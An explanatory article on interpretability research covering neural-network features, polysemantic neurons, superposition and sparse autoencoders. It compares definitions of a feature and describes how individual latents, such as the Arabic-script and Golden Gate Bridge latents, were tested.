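# What a feature is in a neural network, and how many a large language model might contain

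## Why do researchers speak of features rather than neurons?

A feature is a pattern of activity inside a neural network that goes with some recognisable property of the input. In a large language model, a network that reads text and predicts how it continues, the property might be that the text is in Arabic script or that it mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers disagree about the exact definition. They use the term because they want to explain what a model computes in terms of its parts. A model has billions of learned numbers, called weights, with no indication of what each one is for. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work this out, began with the most obvious part, the neuron, and found that it often does not correspond to anything a person could name. The number of features in a model became a question only after that, because neurons can be counted directly.

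### Tokens, vectors and directions

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. Each layer of the network updates these lists. The model uses the final list at each position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores give the probabilities of the next token. The list that one layer computes at one token is called an activation vector, and its number of entries is the layer's width, d.

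Most language models are transformers, in which each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then processes each token's vector separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how each layer adds the outputs of its two blocks to a running sum, the residual stream. A later layer can therefore still use what an early layer added.

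The neurons are inside the MLP block. The block multiplies the incoming vector by a weight matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the residual stream. Each entry just after the nonlinear function is a neuron. A common choice of function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Gemma-2-2B, a small model by current standards, has 239,616 MLP neurons, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

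One can read an activation vector along a direction, which is a fixed combination of neurons, instead of looking at a single neuron. The reading is a dot product, found by multiplying each entry of the vector by the matching entry of the direction and adding the results. If a layer has two neurons and its activation vector is (3, 4), the reading along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Along (0.8, −0.6) it is 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0, so whatever the network stores along that second direction is absent here, even though both neurons are active. Looking at the first neuron alone is the same as reading along the direction (1, 0), which gives 3.

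The next layer takes this kind of reading when it multiplies by its weights, so the network can read a quantity stored along any direction as easily as one stored in a single neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives this as one reason to expect networks to store features as directions. It also cites an older finding about word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had their own direction.

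### Where the neuron fails

A layer with thousands of entries has too many possible states for anyone to examine them all. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah compared this problem to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. A program's memory also has an enormous number of states, and a programmer copes by dividing it into variables and working out what each one represents. Olah argued that activations need to be divided and interpreted in the same way.

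Neurons are a reasonable choice of variables to try because the nonlinear function in the MLP block acts on each neuron separately. In the residual stream, one could rotate every vector and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and the model would behave identically with entirely different coordinates. This does not work for the neurons inside the MLP block, because the nonlinear function depends on their particular axes. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis. It makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

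In image models, a single neuron often responds to one recognizable thing. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found some that respond to curves at a particular orientation and others that respond to dogs' heads. But they also found one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to excite it contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtle property that cats and cars share. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between neurons hard to interpret, since a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each represents 25 possible connections between meanings.

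The problem turned out to be worse in language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, about as simple as a language model with neurons can be. One of those neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Knowing that this neuron is active tells us very little about the input, and if it raises the probability of some next token, it is unclear which of the four kinds of text accounts for the effect.

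The same model also shows the converse problem, a property that no single neuron represents. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens. When Bricken and colleagues examined the twenty texts that most activated each neuron, they found Arabic for only one neuron, in one of its twenty texts. The neuron whose activity tracked Arabic most closely responded to a mix of non-English languages. Yet Arabic script stood out clearly along a direction to which 27 neurons contributed appreciably. Someone inspecting the neurons one at a time would have wrongly concluded that the model barely represented Arabic.

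*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites a study in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, under 2% of the total. Some of that shortfall may be due to GPT-4's limits as an explainer. A reader replying to the post imagined someone ignorant of thermodynamics examining a direction that tracks entropy. Because entropy rises both when things get warmer and when two gases mix, the direction would look polysemantic to someone who lacks the concept.

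### Rotated axes and superposition

A neuron can respond to several things for more than one reason. The least problematic is that the feature directions are rotated relative to the neurons. If a layer has two neurons and two features, each feature on its own neuron, and the feature directions are turned by 45 degrees, both neurons now respond to both features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that the two directions are still at right angles, that a reading along either one is exact, and that turning the axes back recovers the original arrangement. If rotation were the only cause, a layer of width d would hold at most d features, and the task would be to find the right axes.

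Superposition occurs when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A plane has only two perpendicular directions, so a third direction must overlap with at least one of them, and no rotation can give every feature its own axis. Olah and colleagues introduced the term in 2020 to describe something they saw in InceptionV1. One layer contained a clean car detector, but the next layer spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. The researchers suggested that this saved neurons and did little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appeared together.

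Shi and colleagues work through a small case that shows why overlap between feature directions does little harm when few features are active. Three features lie in a plane, with directions of length 1 set 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −½. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU removes the negative values and leaves 1, 0, 0, which is exactly right, and the same holds at any strength. If two features are active at strength 1, each reads 1 − ½ = ½ and the third reads zero after the ReLU, so the reading has the right features at half their strength. If all three are equally active, the directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, so no method of reading it can distinguish this case from one where nothing is active.

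Interference is the error that one active feature causes in the reading of another. It can make the reading too high or too low. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of five directions arranged as a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. When two neighbouring features are active at strength 1, the reading along each of their directions is 1.31 rather than 1.

A network benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is inactive on most inputs. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training a small network to store five artificial features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active often, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%,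 it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Properties of text are plausibly sparse, since most tokens have nothing to do with Korean or HTTP requests. A wide layer can also fit far more nearly perpendicular directions than a plane can.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, so finding a polysemantic neuron is not enough to infer superposition. Rotation is one reason, and Bricken and colleagues discovered another when they tried to train models without superposition. In a simple example, a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of input, A to D, are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly on A and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and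 the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the neuron with two meanings because its loss is lower, although nothing here is in superposition.

According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* says that superposition probably accounts for a substantial part of polysemanticity, which seems reasonable, but it doesn't demonstrate this. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence that features outnumber neurons, and that claim needs other support.

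### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

If features are directions, and few of them are active on any one token, then it should be possible to work back from a large collection of activation vectors to the directions that produced them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that researchers train on activation vectors recorded from the model. It approximates each activation vector x as a fixed vector plus a weighted sum of directions:

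x ≈ b + f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + f_F(x)v_F

Here b is a learned bias, v₁ to v_F are the learned directions, and fᵢ(x) is the amount of direction i present in x. The list of directions is called the dictionary, and each entry is called a latent. The researcher chooses the dictionary size F before training and normally makes it larger than d.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the method in full. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes the amounts:

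fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

This is a dot product with a learned reading direction eᵢ, plus a learned offset cᵢ. A negative offset works as a threshold, so that faint interference comes out as zero. The second half, the decoder, puts the amounts into the weighted sum above to get a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts all these quantities to make the following as small as possible on average:

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁(x)|v₁| + … + f_F(x)|v_F|)

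The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original vector and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the latents' total activity. A dictionary with more directions than dimensions generally allows infinitely many ways of writing the same vector, and the penalty favours those that use little activity, which in practice means few latents. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. The lengths |vᵢ| are included because the autoencoder could otherwise make the penalty negligible without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking all the amounts and lengthening all the directions to compensate.

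Templeton and colleagues applied this to the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Some latents were dead, which the team defined as staying at zero over a sample of ten million tokens. Dead latents describe nothing, so the nominal size of a dictionary can overstate how much it contains. Bricken and colleagues had dealt with this problem by checking for dead latents during training and resetting their encoder weights to match inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

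The encoder is deliberately simple. Stronger algorithms exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that they might recover structure that the model itself cannot access, whereas an autoencoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers. Even so, the main doubt about the method remains. Training uses only the activation vectors and ignores what the model then does with them, so a latent could be a convenient description of the activations without being anything the model uses. Levine notes that classical theorems guarantee recovery of the true dictionary if activity is exactly sparse and its combinations are well spread, but that the features of real networks violate these conditions because they tend to occur together.

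### The case for neurons reopened

Work from 2026 suggests that researchers may have given up on neurons too completely. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. About 200 neurons were nearly sufficient, a set as small as those built from sparse-autoencoder latents. Neurons had done worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the output of the MLP block, after the second matrix, where the axes have no special status. Using the neurons themselves made the sets roughly a hundred times smaller. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), by Tigges and colleagues, has since reported evidence of sparse computation by neurons in a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

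*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input. In late layers, latents that closely matched a single neuron accounted for over half of all latent activity. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as latents at their strongest activations, but over the broader range of weaker activations they responded to a mixture of things.

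Neurons did much worse on narrow properties. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the unit that best detected the phrase and checked whether the text that activated the unit most contained it. The text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases when the unit was a transcoder latent, but in almost none when it was a neuron. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, whose design gives it many more neurons, the figure for neurons rose to 20.1%.

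## What exactly is a feature?

Researchers use the word "feature" for several kinds of object, so comparing neurons with latents can show which is easier to interpret or better at detecting a phrase, but not which is a feature. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds that are common in interpretability: single neurons, directions in activation space, entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and the nodes of a circuit, which is a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour. Each gives a different count. The architecture fixes the number of neurons, a researcher chooses the size of a dictionary, and the nodes of a circuit vary with the behaviour under study.

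Joshi and colleagues themselves use a much less demanding definition, in which a feature is any subspace of a layer's representation space. A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through zero. Researchers then test by experiment whether a particular subspace means anything. This definition suits their paper, which is about the causal evidence that interpretability claims need, because it assumes very little in advance. But even a layer of width two contains infinitely many such lines, so the definition can't be used to count features.

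### Three candidates from 2022

For *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and found a drawback in each.

The most permissive definition counts any function of the input as a feature, meaning any rule that assigns a number to every possible input. "Contains a cat" and "contains a car" are then features, and so are their sum and their difference. Elhage and colleagues regarded the sum and difference as mixtures of features. The properties that researchers keep finding in networks seem to be basic abstractions for reasoning about the data, and the same ones form reliably in different models, which nobody expects of a mixture like "contains a cat" minus "contains a car".

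It is harder than it looks to say what is wrong with the mixtures. Suppose that a layer stores the amount of cat, c, along a direction u and the amount of car, r, along a direction v. The activation vector is then cu + rv, and a little algebra gives another way of writing it:

cu + rv = ½(c + r)(u + v) + ½(c − r)(u − v)

The right-hand side describes a layer that stores the sum and the difference of cat and car, each along its own direction. A single vector gives no reason to prefer either description, but sparsity does. When an image contains a cat and no car, r is zero and the left-hand side has one non-zero amount, while the right-hand side has two. This is a reason to prefer cat and car to their mixtures, but it depends on how often things occur together in the data, which is not part of the definition of a feature as any function.

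A feature could instead be a property that people can understand. This definition excludes cat-minus-car, but it makes features depend on what people know. Elhage and colleagues gave the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. If AlphaFold relied on an important chemical structure that chemists had never noticed, that structure would not be a feature until chemists understood it, and AlphaFold would then gain a feature without having changed.

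Human concepts also have no fixed level of detail. In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and whether a network should represent a greyhound with its own feature or as a variation on "dog". People understand both words, so requiring features to be interpretable does not settle these questions.

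In their paper, Elhage and colleagues thought of a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curves qualify, since curve detectors appear in many kinds of vision models once the models are sophisticated enough. An undiscovered chemical structure could also qualify, but cat-minus-car presumably would not.

Elhage and colleagues conceded that this definition is slightly circular. A neuron in the larger network is evidence for a feature only if it is dedicated to one property. But a neuron that responds to cats and cars could be dedicated to the single property "cat or car", and to rule that out, one must already regard cats and cars as two features. The word "reliably" helps somewhat, because an accidental pairing of cats with cars would probably not recur from one network to the next.

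A more practical problem is that researchers can use the definition to confirm a feature but can hardly ever use it to rule one out. It requires only that the property gets its own neuron at some network size. Elhage and colleagues expected that even arbitrarily large networks could keep a large fraction of their features in superposition, but that any particular feature would eventually get a neuron as networks grow, provided that features differ in importance. Both can be true if a growing network keeps adding less important features. Finding a curve neuron across many models therefore shows that curves are a feature, while failing to find a neuron for some other property shows only that the network may be too small. Researchers have not found dedicated neurons for most of the features they suspect in language models.

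The definition is also a poor basis for counting the features in a given layer of a given model, because it includes any property that would get neurons in some network. And it covers only properties of the input. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* gives the example of a loop counter, which records how many times a program has repeated a step. A network could well contain something similar, which would have a clear role in the computation without corresponding to anything in the text.

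Elhage and colleagues did not insist on any of the three definitions. They thought it important not to commit to one too early, and cited Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, which illustrates how often researchers need to rethink their definitions.

### The pattern and what it stands for

Some of the confusion is about whether features are in the network or in the world. Iwan Williams, a philosopher who works on representation in minds and brains, collected examples in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024). In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues described features as connected by weights, which puts them inside the network. But they also wrote of neurons that recognise dog-related features, which are parts of a picture. Elhage and colleagues mostly used the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red, but they also called curve detectors features, and those are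 in the network.

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal pattern that does the representing, from its content, which is what the pattern stands for. The lines on a map are a vehicle, and the territory is their content. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, the direction that tracked Arabic script was a vehicle, and the script was its content.

Some apparent disagreements disappear once we distinguish vehicles from contents. Suppose that three patterns in different layers of a model all help it refuse harmful requests. One researcher reports three refusal features and another reports one, and both are right, because the first is counting vehicles and the second is counting contents. The claim that features are linear can cause a similar misunderstanding. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of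 the input, even when a layer stores each one along a straight direction. Someone who calls features linear because of how the model stores them may therefore agree with someone who calls them nonlinear because of how the model computes them.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the distinction also separates two research questions. The first is whether a language model represents causal information about real things or only the statistical behaviour of words. The second is whether the patterns that carry this information line up with neurons or with other directions. The answer to one question can change without changing the answer to the other, and each question has its own count.

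Contents are the harder of the two to pin down. A pattern that is active on Arabic text might stand for the letters of the Arabic alphabet, or for something that also depends on grammar, and the texts that activate it may fit both interpretations. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for a pattern to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the input, for example by indicating Arabic when the text is in English. The last condition is the least obvious, and it reflects the idea that nothing can represent unless it can also misrepresent.

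Contents also differ in kind. Williams and colleagues take up the philosopher David Chalmers's point that talk of features obscures the difference between representing an object or a property and representing a whole fact. A model might have one pattern for Paris and another for being a capital city. It is an open question whether it also has a pattern for the fact that Paris is the capital of France, and anyone counting contents would have to decide whether to count such a fact as an additional item.

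A reader who replied to Williams's 2024 post thought a different ambiguity was easier to miss. Some researchers identify features by their local statistics, such as how sparsely they occur, and others by their effect on the whole computation. Current definitions differ mainly on this point.

### Definitions in current use

Researchers who define features explicitly often call them the computational primitives of the network, meaning the basic variables of the algorithm it carries out. This is a literal reading of Olah's comparison with a compiled program, which matched the program's variables to neurons or feature directions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise describe features as the relevant variables in the model's computation. They add that these variables are generally not neurons or weights, and that researchers must posit them and then discover them, as physicists did with subatomic particles.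 On this definition, the loop counter is a feature even though it is not a property of the input. Cat-minus-car is a feature only if the network computes with it.

The obvious problem is that a network might not implement any single clean algorithm, and people might not recognise the algorithm if it did. Identifying the algorithm is difficult even in tiny networks. Researchers trained one to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. After checking every possible input, they concluded that its MLP block multiplied sines and cosines from the previous stage. Later work found that the block approximated an integral of trigonometric functions. The two accounts may be compatible, since the integral could be how the block performs the multiplication, but then it is unclear which account describes the primitives. The cases where researchers can be most confident about primitives all come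 from small networks like this one.

In practice, researchers usually mean something looser. A feature is a salient property of the input that the model represents, where changing the representation changes the model's behaviour in a sensible way. The Golden Gate Bridge and Arabic script are features in this sense. The property does not have to be a basic step of any algorithm, which makes such features much easier to find. The drawback is that overlapping properties can all count as features. For example, "dog", "greyhound" and "pet" might each be salient, and a researcher might be able to manipulate each of them.

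*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* describes a case where the two definitions give different answers. The DeepMind researcher used sparse autoencoders to study how small language models handle relative clauses, and found latents that seemed to carry a noun's number (singular or plural) in that computation. But across the whole dataset, many of these latents responded most strongly to something more specific. Someone looking for primitives would call such a latent a noun-number feature, while someone looking for salient properties would name it after the more specific thing. The researcher took the first view, and held that a feature's meaning is its use in the network and need not be the same everywhere.

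In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a more careful version of the practical definition, in which a feature is a geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts a concept and causally influences the model's behaviour related to that concept. They say "structure" to leave open whether features are directions or have more complicated shapes. A concept is a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable in different contexts. Unlike "bank", "financial institution" names a single concept, because its meaning stays fairly stable from one text to another.

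This definition is about vehicles, and it requires both statistical and causal evidence. Barez and colleagues introduce features as representations of concepts that humans can interpret, but their formal definition has no such restriction, and they say explicitly that a concept may lack any natural human description. A structure in AlphaFold that represents unknown chemistry is therefore a feature under the formal definition but not under the informal one. They also say that one concept may have several features. A direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests need not be the only structure involved in refusal, and nobody can infer the number of features from the number of concepts, or the reverse.

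Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define a feature as a function z from texts to numbers. It might record whether a text is a question, whether it is about dogs, or whether a number should come next. Its value depends only on the text, so features can exist without any language model. The model has two vectors for each feature. The layer adds the representation vector a to its activation vector when the feature is present, and one can read the feature back by taking the dot product of the activation vector with the probe vector b.

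The two vectors need not be the same, as a small example shows. Let the representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" be (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are not at right angles. A text in which cat has value 2 and happy has value 1 gives the activation vector

2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)

Reading this vector along cat's own representation vector gives 2.6, which is too high because of interference from happy. The probe vector (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to happy's representation vector, so it gives the correct value, 2.6 − 0.6 = 2. For happy, the probe (0, 1.25) gives exactly 1. The phrase "the direction of a feature" is therefore ambiguous, because it could mean the representation vector or the probe vector. A sparse autoencoder also learns one vector for reading each feature and another for rebuilding the activation, and Garg and colleagues see no reason to regard either as the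 feature's true direction.

Their definition also counts any function as a feature, including cat-minus-car, so it implies that there are infinitely many features. This is not a problem in their paper because they ask how many functions a layer can store and read back if only a few are non-zero on any one text, not how many exist. That question about capacity has a mathematical answer whether or not the functions are interesting.

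Much theoretical work goes further and assumes that the features are given. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, the features were numbers the researchers generated and fed in. Joshi and colleagues describe a similar starting point in causal representation learning, a neighbouring field in which researchers assume that the data come from a set of true underlying factors and ask when they can recover them. Assuming the features lets researchers say exactly how many there are and how many a network has represented, but they cannot learn from such results what the features of a language model are.

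### Counting the features of one small layer

The definitions identify different features even when we know everything a layer represents. Suppose someone trains a model to classify an image of a single object as a red egg, a red cube, a blue egg or a blue cube. At one layer, the activation vector has two entries that matter. The first is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is 1 for a cube and −1 for an egg, so a red egg gives (1, −1). The next layer uses both entries to compute the answer. The vector also weakly encodes other properties, such as a furry surface or slight translucence, which make a particular answer slightly more likely. Researchers have twenty images to examine the model on.

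If features are computational primitives, the layer has two, colour and shape. A programmer would use these variables to describe what the network does, and someone might even have set the weights by hand so that it works this way.

We could equally well say that the layer has four features, one for each kind of object. Each feature has its own direction, and any image activates exactly one of them. This description reproduces the main part of the activation vector as accurately as the two-feature description does. It groups images much as a software tester divides possible inputs into classes that the program should handle the same way.

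Each of the twenty images could also have its own feature, which amounts to a lookup table. The table would correctly describe the model's behaviour if those images were the only inputs the model could ever receive, although it seems to explain nothing. For some of the facts that language models can give, a table may be the best account available. No rule connects celebrities to their dates of birth, so a model that can give the dates has presumably memorised them one at a time.

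All six candidates meet Barez and colleagues' requirement that a feature be predictive and causally relevant, so the requirement does not settle whether the layer has two features or four. For example, the direction (1, 0) predicts red objects, and pushing the activations along it changes the answer "blue cube" to "red cube". The direction halfway between red and cube has its highest reading on red cubes, and pushing the activations far enough along it makes the model answer "red cube" whatever the image shows. Under the definition that Garg and colleagues use, we can tell that the number of features is infinite without examining the layer.

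Sparse autoencoders would not favour the primitives either. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so an autoencoder with its bias at zero needs four latents to record colour and shape: red, blue, cube and egg. Every image activates two of them at strength 1, for a total of 2. An autoencoder with one latent for each kind of object also needs four, but every image activates only one, at strength √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstruct the two main entries perfectly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty. Training therefore favours latents for red cubes and blue eggs, even though the network computes with colour and shape.

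In this example the two autoencoders happen to have the same number of latents, but with more colours and shapes the numbers differ. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* considers three colours and three shapes, which give six latents if each latent stands for a colour or a shape and nine if each stands for a combination. With four colours and four shapes, an example that Elhage and colleagues borrow from neuroscience, the numbers are 8 and 16. With a hundred of each they would be 200 and 10,000. The first count adds the number of colours to the number of shapes and the second multiplies them, so the choice between them matters more as the number of properties grows. The number of neurons doesn't show which count is right, since four neurons that are each on or off have enough states to distinguish all 16 combinations in the neuroscience example.

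Experiments can still narrow the choice. Suppose the model sees images with two objects and the layer adds their vectors. A red cube with a blue egg gives (1, 1) + (−1, −1) = (0, 0), and a red egg with a blue cube gives (1, −1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 0). A layer that records only colour and shape this way cannot distinguish the two images. If the model still names the right objects, something in it must record which colour goes with which shape, and the description with two features is incomplete. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem, which Elhage and colleagues mention but set aside.

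### What a count has to specify

Williams and colleagues think that researchers are too quick to assume that a network has one correct decomposition. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without supposing that only one of these levels is real, and an event that is simple at one level, such as a neuron firing, has its own mechanism at the level below. They think researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps explain, predict and change what the network does. The layer that sorts eggs and cubes partly supports this view. Someone checking the model for errors would only need to test each of the four kinds of object, but someone predicting how the model will treat a blue pyramid would probably learn more from knowing that it records colour and shape separately.

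Some descriptions are still better than others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation depends on what the interpreter wants to do and how much precision that takes. But they hold that a network carries out a definite computation, which the intermediate steps of an explanation may or may not match. The images with two objects show how an explanation could fail. Joshi and colleagues take a middle position, that evidence usually narrows the possibilities to a set of equivalent descriptions without selecting one. They compare this to describing the same geometry in Cartesian or polar coordinates. The comparison is misleading for counting features, because a point in a plane has two coordinates in either system, whereas the acceptable descriptions of the egg-and-cube layer have two, four or twenty parts.

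A figure for the number of features means little unless it is clear whether it counts the network's internal representations or the properties they represent, and when a combination of properties counts as a separate feature. Without those definitions, a very large estimate of what a layer could store does not contradict a much smaller number of latents extracted from it, and two equal estimates do not show agreement.

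The definition of a feature also affects which arguments about the number of features are valid. A common argument is that language models must have far more features than anyone has found, because they can state facts for which nobody has found a latent. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* accepts this only on the assumption that a model must explicitly represent everything it knows. The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected that assumption for minds, arguing that a system's knowledge can exist only in how it is disposed to behave. A chess program could always move its knights legally because many small heuristics work together, with no pattern in the program that represents the rule. Counting the facts that such a program knows would overstate the number of its features.

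## What shows that a pattern of activity is a feature?

Most of the definitions researchers use in practice require a feature to predict some property of the input and to influence what the model does. Both are easiest to check when a simple program can tell whether the property is present. Bricken and colleagues ran their most thorough tests on properties defined by a fixed alphabet, such as Arabic script and DNA sequences, and say they chose these cases because they are easy to analyse. Because of that choice, the results show how strong the evidence for a single latent can be, but not how many latents have similar evidence.

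### Five tests on the Arabic-script latent

Specificity is the extent to which the property is present when the latent is active. To measure it, the team scored each token by comparing how probable the text was as Arabic script with how probable it was in the training data as a whole. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. This share rose from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% when its activation was above 5. Weak activity was also less consistent in other latents, and the team thought this might be because a latent's direction was slightly off from the correct one. Strong activity matters more because in a one-layer model a latent's effect on the token scores is roughly proportional to its activation.

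Sensitivity is the converse, the extent to which the latent is active when the property is present. Over 40 million tokens, the latent's activity had a correlation of 0.74 with the Arabic score, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall in exact proportion. The correlation reflects both sensitivity and specificity, since it falls when a latent misses Arabic text and also when it responds to something else. The latent consistently missed the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different latent was active in exactly those places. The tokenizer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the latent responded only to the second, while another latent responded to the first.

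A low correlation can also come from a flawed score. The latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, had a correlation of only 0.38. The team attributed this mostly to the base64 score, which also counted hexadecimal strings, a different format with its own latent. The DNA latent was active on "TGG AGT", which the DNA score did not count because of the space.

These two tests concern only the input, so they cannot show that the model uses the latent. Bricken and colleagues therefore examined the latent's effect on the output in three ways:

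- They multiplied the latent's direction by the model's output weights, which shows how much it raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. Most tokens were near zero, and a separate cluster of Arabic tokens was well above it.
- They ran the model as far as the MLP block, subtracted the latent's contribution, and let the model continue. Its predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. The only predictions that improved were of punctuation that other scripts also use.
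- They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, held the latent at its highest observed value, and let the model write. The text it produced fitted the interpretation of the latent.

The match between input and output is good evidence because the autoencoder never receives any information about the output during training.

The team also checked that no single neuron did the same job, as described in the first section. A pattern doesn't have to pass this check to be a feature, since a feature could lie along one neuron.

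Finally, the researchers trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random starting point and fitted a new dictionary to it. The activity of one latent in that dictionary had a correlation of 0.91 with the activity of the original Arabic latent. The best matches for the DNA and Hebrew latents reached 0.92, and the match for base64 reached 0.85. So the Arabic latent is not an accident of one training run. But the researchers used the same text and the same method of analysis for both models, so these matches cannot show whether a latent reflects the model or the data. The tests on the output are better evidence of which it reflects.

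### The Golden Gate Bridge

Most of what a large model represents can't be checked against a simple rule, such as whether a character belongs to a particular alphabet. For a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed to represent the Golden Gate Bridge, Templeton and colleagues took about a thousand pieces of text on which the latent was active and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each matched that description, from irrelevant to a clean match. Where the latent was strongly active, the text was almost always about the bridge. It was also active, more weakly, on text about other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. The latent responded to pictures of the bridge too, although the autoencoder had been fitted only to text.

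The researchers found sensitivity harder to test because they knew of no unbiased way to generate texts about a concept. As a basic check, they used the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Russian, Korean and Greek. In every language, this latent had the highest average activation of any in the dictionary, so it was not just detecting the English words.

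When the team held the latent at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The description of the latent came from texts in which it was active, and the experiment forced it on where it would normally be inactive, so the experiment tested a new prediction that could have failed. But ten times the maximum is far outside the range that occurs in normal use, so the experiment shows little about what the latent does at ordinary strengths.

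It can be hard to choose between several plausible descriptions of a latent. One latent was active on a misspelt variable name in a Python program, which suggested that it detected typing errors. But it was inactive on misspellings in English prose and active on division by zero, so "errors in code" was a better description. When the researchers set it to a large negative value on a faulty program, the model predicted the output the program would have given without the fault.

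### Six levels of claim

These tests support claims of different kinds. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels in their September 2026 survey, and the Arabic-script latent has evidence of varying strength for each:

| Level | What it claims | Evidence for the Arabic-script latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some way of reading the layer predicts the property better than a guess that ignores the layer | Specificity, and the correlation with the score |
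| 2. Accessibility | A stated type of reading recovers the property to a stated accuracy | Partial |
| 3. Identification | The method has found the feature's own direction, up to sign and scale | Indirect, from recurrence in a second model |
| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when the reconstruction replaces the activations | Only for the dictionary as a whole |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route | Removing the latent and forcing it on |
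| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of changes that nobody used to build it | One informal case, the text written after the list of numbers |

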